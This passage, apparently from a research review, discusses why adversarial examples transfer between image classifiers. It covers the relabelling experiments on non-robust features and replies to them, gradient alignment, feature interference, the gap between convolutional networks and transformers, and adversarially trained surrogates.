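3. Label the altered image t, although a person would still see class y.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

They chose t either at random or by a fixed rule that always paired y with the same t. The table gives test accuracy:

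| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives the stronger evidence because a network that learned from the visible objects would give cats the label the rule pairs with cats and get almost every test image wrong. The new network could score 43.7% only by learning from the perturbations, so they must contain information that also occurs in ordinary images.

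Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on images perturbed with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This is the most direct evidence linking fragile features to transfer, but it is limited to a correlation across five architectures.

### Replies to the relabelling experiment

Some of the accuracy may have come from robust features. In the random version, a perturbation towards "cat" can add a faint trace of a visible cat feature, which the new network can learn. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributed at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy to such traces. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the fixed rule controls for this, because under that rule the robust features point to the wrong label.

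They also answer Eric Wallace's suggestion that the new network merely copies the old one. The experiment works across architectures, so the new network can't be copying weights, and their explanation predicts that it copies features. This seems right, but it means the experiment shows which features a network can learn from another network's perturbations, but not how much an ordinary network relies on them.

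Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some perturbations contain no such features. His attack makes one ResNet-18 choose the wrong class t while keeping ten others correct:

minimize L(f(x + δ), t) + the average of L(fᵢ(x + δ), y) over the ten other networks

He tried the images on a newly trained ResNet-18 and then repeated the relabelling experiment, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

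| Attack | Success on the original network | Success on a new network, with the same label | Accuracy after training on the relabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

A network can therefore have weaknesses that other networks don't share. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and point out that the new network learned nothing from the perturbations that didn't transfer. The experiment makes it less likely that fragile features explain all adversarial examples, but more likely that they explain transfer.

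Nakkiran's results for PGD also suggest that the effect depends on the type of perturbation. The network trained on PGD images gave the true label to 23.7% of test images and the label that the fixed rule paired with the visible object to 40.4%, so it had learned more from the objects than from the perturbations. With an L2 limit of 2.5, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%, closer to what Ilyas and colleagues had found.

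In a second experiment, they tried to remove the fragile features by rebuilding the training images so that only features used by an adversarially trained model remained useful. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports a much weaker result at a perturbation budget of 8/255, with 2.0% accuracy under attack compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. It separates perturbations that use features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Filtering the data evidently doesn't remove all the weaknesses that matter at that budget.

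### Gradient alignment and smooth surrogates

Demontis and colleagues identify three factors that influence transfer: the size of the target's gradient, its alignment with the surrogate's gradient, and how much the surrogate's loss at a given point varies with retraining on a different sample of data. If the loss varies greatly, the attack may reach a local maximum that exists only in that surrogate.

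They tested this on MNIST 8s and 9s and on Android malware, using several types of classifier. For each type, they trained a simpler and a more complex version, mostly by changing how strongly training penalized large weights. The more complex versions had larger input gradients and were easier to fool directly. The simpler ones made better surrogates on average, even with only 20% of the surrogate training data. Across pairs of models, the ratio of transfer error to white-box error tended to be higher when the models' gradients were better aligned.

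These results support the first-order condition, but gradient alignment only partly explains transfer, because it doesn't show why the gradients align. Similar weights or shared features could be the cause. Gradient size is also hard to compare between different kinds of models. In the digit experiment, the more complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients but wasn't the easiest model to fool.

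Perturbations can transfer even to a target without a useful gradient, such as a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Perturbations from most of the other digit classifiers easily fooled random forests. One tree, for example, checked whether a pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Random forests were much more robust to the malware attack, which changed only a few features and was therefore less likely to affect every tree.

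### Do fooled models give the same wrong label?

*Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda et al., 2023) separates transferred errors into "same mistakes", where the target predicts the same wrong label as the surrogate, and different mistakes, where it predicts another wrong label. It found that same mistakes were more common, but that different mistakes made up a "non-trivial portion".

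Whether two models give a perturbed image the same wrong label or different ones does not settle which explanation is right. If the perturbation adds features of a particular class and both models use them, both should predict that class. If it mainly weakens the features of the true class, each model may predict the class it had ranked second. Two models can also share a feature but associate it with different classes. A linear account gives a stronger reason to expect the same label, since similar weights should produce similar scores for every class.

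When an adversarial example causes different mistakes in two models, it counts as transferring only if the attack was untargeted. Liu and colleagues found that untargeted examples made on a single ImageNet model often transferred to another, but few targeted examples kept their chosen label. Two models have more ways to disagree on ImageNet's 1,000 classes than on MNIST's 10, so a tester can learn more by recording the wrong labels along with the success rate.

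### Interference and internal representations

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, propose that attacks can exploit overlap between the directions a network uses to represent different features. A layer often represents more features than it has dimensions, so these directions can't all be perpendicular. If one feature has the direction (1, 0) and another has (0.6, 0.8), adding 0.5 of the second raises the network's reading of the first by 0.3. An attacker can combine many such side effects.

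Stevinson and colleagues controlled this overlap in synthetic networks and found that it was enough to make a model vulnerable. Models trained on similar data also developed similar overlaps, which would explain why perturbations transfer between them. This complements the account by Ilyas and colleagues, because the data influences which features overlap, but a perturbation can work through side effects rather than by reversing a useful feature. The experiments show that this mechanism is possible, but how much it contributes to transfer between ImageNet classifiers is less certain.

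A pixel perturbation can transfer between two networks even if their internal representations differ. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) illustrates this with two networks that compute the same function, although one rotates its hidden values and then reverses the rotation. Any change to the pixels has the same effect on both networks. Adding the same change to their hidden values usually affects them differently, because the change points in a different direction relative to each network's weights. In experiments on image classifiers, perturbations of the pixels transferred but perturbations of the hidden values did not.

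This result means that different internal designs alone can't explain poor transfer. The models must also respond differently to pixel changes. The result doesn't imply that the feature attacks described earlier should fail, because they still change pixels.

### The gap between convolutional networks and transformers

If all networks resembled the same linear classifier, architecture should have little effect on transfer. But attacks transfer weakly from most convolutional networks to transformers, so this resemblance can't be the complete explanation. Under the shared-directions account, the two types should have fewer directions in common, but Tramèr and colleagues didn't test transformers. The other work behind the ten theories of transfer that Djilani and colleagues list used only convolutional or simpler networks as targets.

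Fragile features offer a better explanation if transformers and convolutional networks learn partly different features from the same photographs. Engstrom and colleagues note that some features may be learnable only by certain architectures. This difference could also explain why perturbations made on transformers often transfer better to convolutional networks than the reverse. Tramèr and colleagues reasoned that a perturbation made on a model that uses all the input features should fool models that each use only some of them, but that perturbations made on those narrower models shouldn't transfer to one another. A transformer that used most of a convolutional network's features, plus others, would have a similar advantage. Transfer rates alone can't confirm this because they don't show which features a model uses.

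Gradient alignment predicts weak transfer if the gradients of the two types of model point in different directions. It doesn't explain why attacks transfer better one way than the other, because the cosine between two gradients is the same whichever model is the surrogate. That difference must come from something else, such as the size of the target's gradient or how far its loss must rise before the label changes.

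The similarities between models that help an attack transfer can also depend on the attack. For deepfake detectors, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* links transfer mainly to a shared network design for one attack, and to shared pretraining and training data for a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. It didn't measure gradients, so the reason for the difference is uncertain. Poor transfer may therefore result from a mismatch between the two models or from the choice of attack, rather than from a robust target.

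### Robust surrogates

Demontis and colleagues' account predicts that smoother surrogates transfer better, and light adversarial training of a ResNet-50 did improve transfer. Smoothness alone doesn't explain why stronger training makes the surrogate worse again. The fragile-features account does, if strongly trained models ignore many of those features, as Springer and colleagues suggested. Jiang and Chen cite a 2024 analysis by Zhang and others that combines the two ideas, with adversarial training making the surrogate smoother but its gradients less similar to the target's. This fits the finding that transfer peaks with light training, but why the gradients become less similar is still a conjecture.

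If robust models rely on the same robust features, perturbations should transfer well between them. Awad and colleagues found that, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, attacks from one adversarially trained model to another reduced the target's accuracy to an average of 9.02% between convolutional networks and 11.95% between transformers. *PubDef* (2023) gives some geometric support. It analysed 264 adversarial versions of each of three CIFAR-10 images, and those made on robust models seemed to lie close to a small number of shared directions. Three images are too few to show how general this is.

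Shared features don't guarantee transfer at a small budget, however. At 4/255, perturbations rarely transferred between the adversarially trained models that Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested. The first-order condition suggests this is because a robust model's gradient, like target C's, can have the same sign as the surrogate's at every pixel and still be too small for the perturbation to change the model's label.
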